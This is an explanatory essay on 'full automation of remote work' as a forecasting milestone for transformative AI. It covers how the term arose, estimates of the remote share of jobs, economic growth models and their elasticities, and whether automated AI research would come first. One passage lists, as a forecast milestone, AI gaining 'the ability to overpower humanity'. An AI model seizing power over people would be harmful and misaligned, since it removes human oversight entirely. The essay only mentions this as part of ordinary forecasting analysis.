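# Full automation of remote work as a milestone for transformative AI

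## What does "full automation of remote work" mean, and how does it differ from other definitions of transformative AI?

Full automation of remote work is the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) can do every job that a person could do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. These jobs include programming, accounting, most legal work and much management work. A common variant requires AI to be able to do only 99% of these jobs. Forecasters use the milestone as a concrete stand-in for "transformative AI", a looser term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

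Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, three former researchers at Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, have made the most use of the concept of full automation of remote work. They expect AI that can do this to speed up economic growth enormously, and in 2025 they founded a company to help bring it about. How much of their argument holds depends partly on what counts as remote work and as automating it, and both are less settled than they sound.

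### Where the milestone comes from

The test goes back to *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue published on the forum LessWrong in 2023. Oliver Habryka spent three hours with Erdil, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, trying to find out why people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI forecasting still disagreed so much. To keep them on the same question, he asked in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. He took the wording from a slide deck Cotra had shared, and described the question as very far from a perfect measure of AI risk. It did expose the disagreement, with median answers of 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

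The obvious alternative was to ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Erdil said in the dialogue that he thought the term would age badly. In the future he considered most likely, AI would pass the various tests for AGI at different times. An AI might pass for a person in casual conversation and still be unable to replace anyone in an ordinary job. Cotra was sympathetic to this point but thought it mattered less, because she expected everything people might plausibly mean by AGI to arrive within a few years. The choice of milestone would change a forecast by a few years at most if Cotra is right, but could change it by decades if Erdil is.

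*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) keeps this test and makes "full automation of remote work" its main forecasting target, with a median about 20 years away. This was Erdil's own view, and many of his colleagues at Epoch expected it much sooner. Barnett, in an article for Epoch AI, defines remote work as work that a person can perform entirely from home using digital tools, a computer and an internet connection, and asks how much the economy would grow if AI did all of it. Outside Epoch, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also singles out remote cognitive jobs as likely to be taken over by AI, according to Business Today's *End of work-from-home?* (2025).

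Besiroglu has mostly talked about a larger goal, with remote work as the first stage. When he and his two co-founders launched Mechanize in April 2025, he announced that the company would build tools for "the full automation of all work" (quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'*). He said the immediate focus was white-collar work rather than manual labour that would need robots, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times profile, also reports that the founders expect to automate most white-collar jobs eventually.

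Mechanize started with a single profession, software engineering, but its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. It builds simulated workplaces that AI labs use to train their models. In these environments, a model gets a task, such as fixing a bug or reorganising a body of code, and then receives a grade that serves as its training signal. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*, doubted that the method would carry over to nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. Those jobs are a large part of what the milestone covers.

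The launch angered people who had thought of Epoch as a neutral observer. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and another critic whom Dyos quotes took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of more capable AI. Barnett described the company as a bet that most of AI's value will come from broad automation (the use of AI for ordinary work across the economy) and not from "geniuses in a data center". The founders had argued for this thesis as researchers, and they also have a conflict of interest because they now stand to gain if investors and customers believe it.

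Reading their arguments as marketing would be a mistake, though. Erdil held an even longer timeline in 2023, before the company existed, and the 20-year median came out within days of its launch, which would be an odd way to attract business. Their commercial interest is more relevant to their claims about the size of the market. Mechanize's website gave its potential market as all wages paid worldwide, about $60 trillion a year, of which about $18 trillion goes to workers in the United States.

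### How much work is remote

The standard estimate of how many US jobs can be done from home comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written in the first months of the Covid pandemic. Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a database of almost 1,000 occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They excluded an occupation if surveys of its workers showed any of several disqualifying traits, such as using email less than once a month, spending most of the day on foot, or handling objects as a very important part of the job. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, 46% of US wages.

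The paper calls this estimate an upper bound. Its list of job traits includes those that rule out working from home but not those that only make it difficult. It classifies 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed reasonable in the spring of 2020, when schools were teaching remotely. Classifying teachers as unable to work from home would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day.

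For the Epoch AI article, Barnett used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label every individual task in the same database, O*NET, as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as remote. Although this figure is close to Dingel and Neiman's, the two results do not agree, because only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. Counting only the top three tasks raised that share to just 18%.

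Part of the gap arises because the two estimates count different things. Dingel and Neiman count jobs, so an occupation with millions of workers weighs more than a rare one, and they include any occupation that nothing on their list rules out. Barnett's 13% is a share of occupations, and an occupation passes only if all five of its tasks can be done remotely. If remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, fewer than one occupation in 200 would pass (0.34⁵ is about 0.005). Since 13% do, remote tasks must cluster heavily in certain occupations, though most occupations still mix remote and in-person tasks.

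Barnett's own explanation is that people accepted lower standards during the pandemic, using remote versions of services they would normally want in person, such as doctor's appointments. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what work could continue in an emergency, while Barnett wanted to know what an AI with control of a computer might soon take over. For Barnett's purpose, the task count seems the better guide. By that count, AI that could do all remote tasks would fully automate fairly few occupations but would take over a large share of the work in many others.

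The dollar estimates use the more generous count. Erdil takes labour's share of US output, about 60%, applies Dingel and Neiman's 46%, and gets roughly $7.4 trillion a year in wages for jobs that people could do remotely. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplies by four to get $30 trillion for the world, then lowers this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. That adjustment is reasonable, since Dingel and Neiman find that countries with incomes below a third of the US level may have only half the American share. But the $20 trillion figure is still likely to be high because the calculation starts from an upper bound.

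### What the wording leaves open

The 2023 question was about "current fully remote jobs", which literally means jobs that people already did remotely in 2023. Erdil's 2025 estimate of economic value covers a larger group, the jobs that people could do remotely. Barnett's figures are about tasks. Writers switch between these three targets without much comment.

The word "current" fixes the list of jobs at a date. This makes the test easier to check, but AI could pass it while people earn their living from remote jobs created after that date. A test based on whatever remote jobs exist at the time of testing would be harder to pass, and the list of jobs would keep changing.

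Erdil changed his threshold from 99% to "complete automation" when he updated his forecast under the dialogue in early 2025, and the difference may be significant. If 37% of American jobs could be remote, that is more than 50 million jobs, and 1% of them is about half a million, more than all the researchers at the leading AI labs combined. AI could therefore meet the 99% threshold without being able to do AI research, but complete automation requires it. If automated research is the main thing to watch for, the last 1% could matter more than the rest.

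The largest ambiguity is whether "full automation" means that remote work is automatable (AI could do it) or automated (AI does it in practice). The 2023 question was about whether the work was automatable. Cotra spoke in the dialogue of "drop-in replacements" for remote workers, regardless of whether anyone had rolled them out. Erdil expected a substantial gap between the two. Even if perfect digital copies of a productive human worker became available, he thought they would take a few years, and perhaps as many as ten, to transform the economy, because people would not start using them at once.

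People often confuse AI's ability to do jobs with its actual use to do them. In a 2026 discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one participant defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Another replied that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet on it. That doesn't follow, because companies can be slow to adopt AI that is able to do the work, and there may not be enough computer chips to run it everywhere. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the systems predicted by the AI company Anthropic would be able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, but a shortage of chips might limit them to somewhat more than a quarter of that work in America at any one time.

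Erdil's 2025 yardstick is a test of the second kind. He counts remote work as automated once the AI industry's revenue reaches the $20 trillion wage bill, and that revenue depends on how much customers use AI. But if AI labour turns out much cheaper than human labour, AI could be doing all the world's remote work for a fraction of $20 trillion, and the milestone would still look far off by this measure.

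The original wording sets no limit on price. An AI that could replace an accountant at fifty times the accountant's salary would meet the definition, even though almost nobody would use it. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Erdil expects the first systems able to do all remote work to be no better than the human brain at turning computation into economic value, and possibly worse.

Kokotajlo tried to tidy some of this up in the discussion beneath the dialogue, after a reader asked how the forecast related to an AI takeover. He separated four events:

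- AI could do 99% of the tasks of 2023 that people can do remotely, which is the event the dialogue had asked about.
- AI could do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, physical ones included.
- AI actually does 99% of all those tasks.
- AI has the ability to overpower humanity.

Kokotajlo's best guess was that the ability to do all remote tasks would come first and the ability to overpower humanity second, because a takeover would need an agent capable of original research and development but not the sophisticated robots needed for physical work. The ability to do all tasks would follow, and he expected all of this within one year, possibly one month. Actual automation of the whole economy would take longer. Someone who shares Erdil's view can accept these four categories but reject the timetable. Erdil thinks AI will most likely replace people at one task after another through a long stretch of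 dull engineering, in which case years could separate the events on Kokotajlo's list.

### Other definitions

Some rival definitions of transformative AI are based on its impact. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it for Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a very high bar, and Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller. He found that the industrial revolution was a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars on six historical measures of human wellbeing and power.

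Nobody can tell whether such a test has been met until the transition is well under way. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale. A growth threshold is at least quantitative. Forecasters often use "explosive growth" to mean economic growth of 30% a year or more, roughly ten times today's pace. But this threshold also measures consequences, and an economy might fail to reach it for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

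Karnofsky recognized this difficulty and added a more detailed definition. One way to satisfy it is AI that can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of the world's wages. This is the closest precursor to the remote-work test, but it specifies what the AI may cost and is harder to meet. Erdil estimates that remote work earns $20 trillion, a third of the $60 trillion that Mechanize gives for all wages, so AI that did every remote job and nothing else would fall well short of half.

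Karnofsky's other main route is AI that can fill all the functions of human scientists in developing some world-changing technology. The ability to do all remote work might not be enough for that either. Dingel and Neiman classify only 54% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences as doable from home, and the rest presumably involve a laboratory or fieldwork. Conversely, AI with a few narrow abilities might meet Karnofsky's definition by transforming one branch of engineering, while still being unable to do many remote jobs.

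Definitions by breadth are based on how much of human work AI can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A 2014 survey of researchers, which Karnofsky cites, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Taken literally, both definitions include physical work. Even on the generous count, 63% of American jobs cannot be done from home, so AI without robots would not reach "most" professions. But because both definitions require only "most" work or professions, AI could also meet them with large gaps in its office skills.

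Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system that outperforms leading experts across most fields. Redwood Research reads this definition as nearly implying full automation of remote work. But AI could automate remote work without meeting Amodei's definition, because most remote jobs, such as processing insurance claims, require only ordinary competence.

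The last family of definitions is based on research ability. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI could reach this milestone while still being unable to do most remote work. People track it because they expect it to come early and speed up later progress. The group also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI would be able to do nearly all remote work.

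| Definition | Would AI that did all remote work, and nothing physical, meet it? | Could AI meet it with much remote work still out of reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial-revolution test | Only if large economic effects follow | Yes, through a few decisive technologies |
| Growth of 30% a year | Only if physical work does not hold output back | Possibly |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not, if physical work counts | Yes |
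| High-level machine intelligence (2014) | No | Yes |
| Powerful AI | Probably, if "all" includes the best researchers' desk work | Hardly |
| Automated Coder | Yes | Yes |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Not necessarily | No |

The remote-work test's advantages are mostly practical. It excludes robotics, and Barnett's Epoch AI article gives a good reason to. AI has advanced quickly at language and vision, but when he wrote, a robot that could fully clean a suburban home still looked years away. A test that required robotics could leave people unprepared for a very large change in office work. The remote-work test also refers to existing jobs, whose employers know whether the work is good, so there is less room to argue about what intelligence is. Because these jobs have a wage bill, economists can also include the milestone in their models.

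These advantages have limits. The test was concrete in principle but hard to apply in April 2025, when Erdil conceded that no benchmark captured the ability to automate remote work. The definition also leaves out robotics, so about two thirds of tasks would still need a person's physical work or presence. Whether AI that did all remote work would be "transformative" depends on how much the remaining tasks would hold back the economy. Barnett's estimates of the effect of automating remote work range from a doubling of US output to more than a tenfold increase.

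## How much would the economy grow if AI did all remote work?

Barnett's estimates all come from one equation. They differ widely mostly because he uses different values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Economists who expect much smaller gains use nearly the same equation with a lower elasticity.

### Barnett's model

In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett explains the elasticity with two historical examples. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies. Machines later made food much cheaper to produce, but people can only eat so much, so agriculture shrank to 1–2% of US output. Making farms even more efficient now adds little to total output. In Britain during the industrial revolution, by contrast, power looms and spinning machines made cloth cheaper, people bought far more of it, and textiles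 became a key part of the economy.

If the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work is below 1, remote work would follow the path of farming, because non-remote work would become the scarce input that limits output. If the elasticity is above 1, remote work would follow the path of textiles, and the economy would shift towards whatever AI can produce cheaply.

Barnett uses a standard equation that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

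Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is total output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of non-remote work and A is the general level of technology. The weight on remote work, a, is 0.34, Barnett's figure for the remote share of tasks. The number r sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r).

To represent full automation, Barnett multiplies R by 100 to 1,000, which would mean tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that ten billion of them would need computing power equivalent to about 250 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, and thinks the world could have that much in the early 2030s.

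Suppose R, N and Y all start at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the equation becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). Raising R to 1,000 shrinks the first term almost to zero, but the second stays at 0.66, so output rises to about 1/0.66, or 1.5. Even an infinite supply of AI workers would raise output no further than about 1.5. At an elasticity of 1, the equation is Y = R^0.34 × N^0.66, and the same thousandfold increase in R multiplies output by about 10. At an elasticity of 10, it multiplies output by about 300.

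The table gives more values, assuming that the amount of non-remote work stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times as much remote work | Output with 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 130 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

To get his low estimate of a doubling, Barnett also assumes that about half of the people who lose remote jobs take up non-remote work. That increases N by about a quarter and, at an elasticity of 0.5, brings output to about 1.9 times its original level.

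Over ten years, a doubling of output means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means about 26%. The tenfold rise is slightly below the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth, which would multiply output almost fourteenfold in a decade. Barnett thinks a tenfold expansion is probable and a hundredfold one is possible. His optimistic scenario, which uses an elasticity of 10, gives a 31- to 300-fold expansion, so he seems to be discounting his own model quite heavily.

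The equation leaves out capital, such as machines, buildings and land, which amounts to assuming that investment in them keeps pace with the AI workers. That seems fine for a modest expansion, but it is a strong assumption for an economy growing by a quarter every year.

### Is the elasticity really above 1?

Barnett's main evidence is the Covid pandemic. US output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, while roughly a third of workers switched to remote work. He argues that output should have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, and that much of the fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. When he fits his equation to US data since 2008, he gets an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns readers to take the exact figure with "a huge grain of salt".

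The pandemic is weak evidence about whether more office work could make up for a shortage of nurses or bricklayers. The people who went home in 2020 mostly had jobs that suited remote work, and they kept doing much the same tasks online. Government stimulus also propped up the economy, and Barnett acknowledges that official statistics may have missed a decline in the quality of services that moved online.

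He also considers another explanation for why output held up during the pandemic, which is that people could do far more work remotely than anyone had realized. He says it shouldn't matter much which explanation is right, since AI could take over a lot of work either way. But it does matter in his own model, where at an elasticity of 0.5, raising the remote share from 34% to 60% lifts the maximum gain from 1.5 times to 2.5 times.

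His second source is research on skilled and unskilled labour, which he uses as a proxy because remote jobs often require a degree. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most fell between 1 and 3, and that publication bias had probably pushed them down from a true value nearer 4. The proxy is flawed because graduates can do physical work, which AI can't do without a robot. A warehouse that can't find enough unskilled workers can hire skilled ones, and some of the measured flexibility presumably comes from people moving between kinds of work in this way.

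For his pessimistic case, Barnett uses the elasticity of substitution between food and everything else, which are very hard to substitute since other goods are little use to a starving person. Economists often set this elasticity at around 0.5, and he treats that as a lower bound for remote and non-remote work. However, the food figure is largely an assumption, and it describes what consumers buy, not how companies combine different kinds of work. Some estimates of how easily US industries can replace one purchased input with another are close to zero.

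A correction can also make the gains larger. Weighting remote work by its share of wages (46%, according to Dingel and Neiman) instead of its share of tasks (34%) would raise the maximum gain before anyone changes jobs from about 1.5 times to 1.9 times, at an elasticity of 0.5.

### Why a high elasticity might not last

Even if Barnett is right that the elasticity is about 10 today, that number describes how the economy responds to small changes in the amount of remote work, and it may not hold for a thousandfold change.

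A critic of Barnett's article demonstrated this with an imaginary economy of two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Accounting uses mostly remote work and bricklaying mostly in-person work, but both need some of each and can hardly replace one with the other. Customers switch very easily between the two industries' products, so when AI makes remote work cheap, they buy more accounting, and in-person workers move to accounting firms. At first the economy as a whole looks extremely flexible, with an elasticity of about 10. But once nearly all in-person workers are in accounting, output can't grow much further, because accounting firms still need some in-person work for every job.

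How soon this happens depends on how much in-person work accounting needs. Total output stalls at about 2.3 times its starting level if in-person work makes up a quarter of the industry's inputs, but rises about 50-fold if it makes up 1%. An early bottleneck is therefore consistent with the elasticity measured today, though the example doesn't prove that one would occur. It would be more useful to know how little in-person work the most digital industries could operate with, but nobody has measured that well.

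The customers in this example are also unrealistically flexible, since real people will not give up housing for more bookkeeping. But assuming more realistic customers would hardly help Barnett's argument, because the elasticity would then be lower from the start.

Barnett corrected an error the critic had found in his charts, and his article now allows for displaced workers moving into non-remote jobs. This raises the ceiling on output but doesn't address the possibility that the elasticity falls as AI labour becomes abundant.

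### Explosive growth or weak links

Barnett's equation describes a one-off jump in output, whereas the theory of explosive growth describes a self-reinforcing process. In today's economy, companies can reinvest their output in more machines but not in more people, so eventually there are too few workers to run the machines. If AI and robots could do everything people do, companies could reinvest output in more workers as well.

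A hypothetical economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and produces 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. If production no longer needed people and nothing else changed, this economy would grow by 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. For growth to reach 30%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year. AI would therefore have to be very productive for its cost, as well as able to do the work.

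Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed this theory in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace people at most or all tasks, but they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, assuming near-complete automation. They considered bottlenecks a fairly weak objection because output could rise enormously before reaching them. Epoch's GATE model, released in 2025, takes a similar approach. It links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth.

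However, near-complete automation goes well beyond remote work. The economist Pascual Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which an economy can't keep growing without, from "supplementary" work, which it can leave to people. In his analysis, growth comes to depend on the expansion of computing power only once all bottleneck work is automated. Building, repairing and transporting things looks like bottleneck work, and AI that could do only remote jobs would leave most of it to people.

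*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), makes the most detailed case for slower growth. In their model, the economy needs a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks that improve slowest, which they call weak links, hold back everything else.

They apply the model to AI that can do whatever a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour earns about two thirds of US output, and they suppose that AI does half of this work with infinite productivity, which makes the automated share of the economy, s, one third. Output then grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(e/(1 − e)), where e is the elasticity. This is essentially Barnett's equation with an unlimited supply of remote work. At an elasticity of 0.75, output grows to 3.4 times its original level. At 0.5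 it grows to 1.5 times, which matches Barnett's pessimistic case before anyone changes jobs. At their preferred value of 0.3, it grows by only 18%.

That preferred value has fallen. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in a January 2026 draft, and MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes the resulting gain as 50%. By late March they had switched to 0.3, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that a newer version uses 0.2. An article Jones published in the summer puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labour at 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). That figure is similar to the March result, but it is based on cognitive labour being half of all inputs instead of a third. At an elasticity of 0.2, a one-third share would give a gain of only about 11%.

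The history of computers is evidence for a low elasticity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. In this respect, computers have behaved more like farming than textiles. Surveys of how easily capital can replace labour also tend to find elasticities of around 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks should be no higher than that.

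But the history of computers may be a poor guide to AI that could do all remote work. Computers did not make people vastly more productive, Jones argues in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI at this milestone would do those remote tasks too, and would remove many of the weak links that kept faster computers from being more useful.

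A very low elasticity also has strange implications. At 0.2, making 95% of the economy's tasks infinitely productive would only about double output, while at 0.5 it would multiply output by 20. People and companies can redesign products to use less of whatever is scarce, and over a decade or two they would have a strong incentive to. If AI did all the remote work and people still did all the physical work, a gain of between 20% and 100% seems more plausible than Barnett's tenfold rise. Even a 20% gain over ten years would add almost two percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling the US rate.

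### Would robots follow?

All these calculations hold physical work fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. AI could make people better at physical jobs without replacing them, for example by guiding an inexperienced electrician through a repair. Coey raises this possibility in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. If such help made every in-person worker 50% more productive, the maximum gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 1.5 times to 2.3 times.

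AI could have a larger effect by speeding up robotics. If AI could do all remote work, it could do the desk work of robot design and write the control software, though someone would still have to build and test the machines. Barnett leaves this out of his estimates and says that progress in robotics would raise them.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, automation does spread to more tasks over time, and the results vary much more. The slides for Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) show two main scenarios. If automation continues at its historical pace, US growth takes decades to rise from 2% to 3% a year. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches about 7% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Growth then keeps accelerating unless some essential tasks always require people.

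Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor predicts them around 2030, while Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Once robots can do the physical work, human labour is no longer the scarce input, and limits such as energy supply matter more than how easily AI work can substitute for human work.

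This seems right about where the disagreement lies, but the 2030 date is much less certain. It depends on whether AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks carries over to physical ones, and whether the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample. They completed a long desert course in 2005, in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

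## Is remote work a better milestone than automated AI research?

Many forecasters watch for automated AI research instead, since they expect it to speed up later progress. They disagree with Erdil and Barnett about whether AI will take over this research before it can do most office jobs or only after. They also disagree about which kind of automation would add more to the economy.

### The case for broad automation

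Erdil and Barnett set out their view in March 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were answering AI executives such as Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had presented scientific progress as the main way AI would benefit the world. They thought the executives' view was influential even though nobody had supported it with rigorous economics.

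Erdil and Barnett argue that research has contributed less to growth than people tend to assume. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and official statistics attribute only 0.2 percentage points of that to private companies' research. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which brings the total to about 20% of productivity growth. Roughly half of productivity growth came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

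Erdil and Barnett also compare how strongly output responds to labour and to research. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. If those responses stayed constant, a thousand times as much labour would multiply output by about 60, while a thousand times as much research would slightly more than double it. Some economists assume that research drives all productivity growth not due to extra capital. Erdil and Barnett consider this assumption unsupported, but even if it were correct, a thousandfold increase in research would multiply output by only about 8.

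Nobody has seen research grow a thousandfold, so these figures are an unreliable guide to what would happen. They also support the opposite conclusion while AI workers are scarce. By Erdil and Barnett's count, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, but output responds only five times as strongly to it. An extra dollar of research labour would therefore add about four times as much output as an extra dollar of labour elsewhere. This calculation is rough, partly because research also needs equipment, but it suggests that society would gain most by putting its first AI workers into research, even if ordinary work offers the larger total gain.

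Companies might not use AI mainly for research, since most of the benefits of research go to other people. Erdil and Barnett see this as another reason to expect AI in ordinary jobs. They accept, however, that AI used only for research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their claim is about research itself rather than technology, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and a great deal of ordinary work.

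Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. They took 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only 6 of them, such as writing journal articles and grant applications, by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those 6 was among the five most important tasks. The other 8 included preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. A researcher also has to run long projects, coordinate with colleagues and keep track of a lot of information. AI that could do all this could already do many routine jobs, so they expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully automates research.

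Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, though, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers and have no tissue samples to prepare. Only the part of the argument about long, messy projects applies to AI research. Erdil relies on that part in his case for longer timelines, where he says automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general.

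### Could AI research take off on its own?

Suppose AI could do all the work of improving AI software. It would find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find the next improvements sooner. This feedback loop is called a software-only singularity. Whether it would accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The loop speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles.

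Epoch researchers had earlier estimated that such a singularity was about as likely as not, assuming that research effort is all that is needed. Erdil doubts that assumption, because researchers also need chips to run experiments and data to learn from. In the Epoch AI article, he and Barnett point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress. Both have grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments are an important cause of that progress.

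How much automated researchers would speed up AI research depends on how well ideas can replace experiments, and nobody has a good estimate of that. For comparison, Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If ideas and experiments had the same elasticity and counted equally, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make research about five times as fast, which would be a large speed-up but not a singularity.

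Another reason for Erdil's doubt is that many important algorithms seem to work only at large scale, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might be unable to discover or benefit from the next one.

He gives about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress will accelerate tenfold for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He calls his own arguments "not very strong" and says that if they fail, a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. Those numbers are consistent only if he is about 80% confident that the arguments hold, which seems high for arguments he considers weak.

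Erdil finds a broader feedback loop more plausible, in which growth from widespread automation pays for the chips and data centres that AI progress requires. He and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion". But a narrower loop might be enough, because AI that improved chip technology as well as software could get more computing power out of the semiconductor industry without first automating most of the economy.

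### Why research might come first anyway

AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research first, even if it is no easier to automate than other remote work. They know the job well and have years of internal code and experiments to train on. Their researchers are so expensive that AI would be worth using at a price no accounting firm would pay. No law requires a human to do the work. Mistakes also matter less in research than in filing tax returns, because one very good idea can make up for ninety-nine bad ones.

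A more fundamental objection is that full automation of remote work might come only after AI is far beyond human level in some fields. Erdil expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to be not much faster than people. But companies can already pay extra to run AI models faster, and later models may also be more capable than any human expert. If so, companies would first use the best and fastest AI in the few fields where speed and talent are most valuable, and AI research is an obvious candidate. They would finish automating other work, such as that done in insurance offices, only later.

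This doesn't follow if the key fields would stall without growth in the rest of the economy, as Erdil thinks AI research would. But if everyone in AI research thought fifty times more slowly, progress would presumably slow a great deal, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's researchers were already so fast that more speed would hardly help. Erdil's side could answer that companies would make up for slower researchers by hiring many more of them. This answer seems incomplete, because companies would then have to spend far more on salaries relative to chips than they do now.

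Economic output may also be the wrong thing to compare. A government worried about a rival might care more about AI research, chip design and cyberattacks than about cheaper office work, even if the office work added more to GDP.

### The evidence from 2026

Erdil predicted in 2025 that AI would not substantially speed up economic or algorithmic progress until it had automated much of the economy. The best evidence against this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

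METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

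If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

- AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
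- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, the contribution of researchers has to grow by the square of that number, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's very uncertain final estimate is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, though people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

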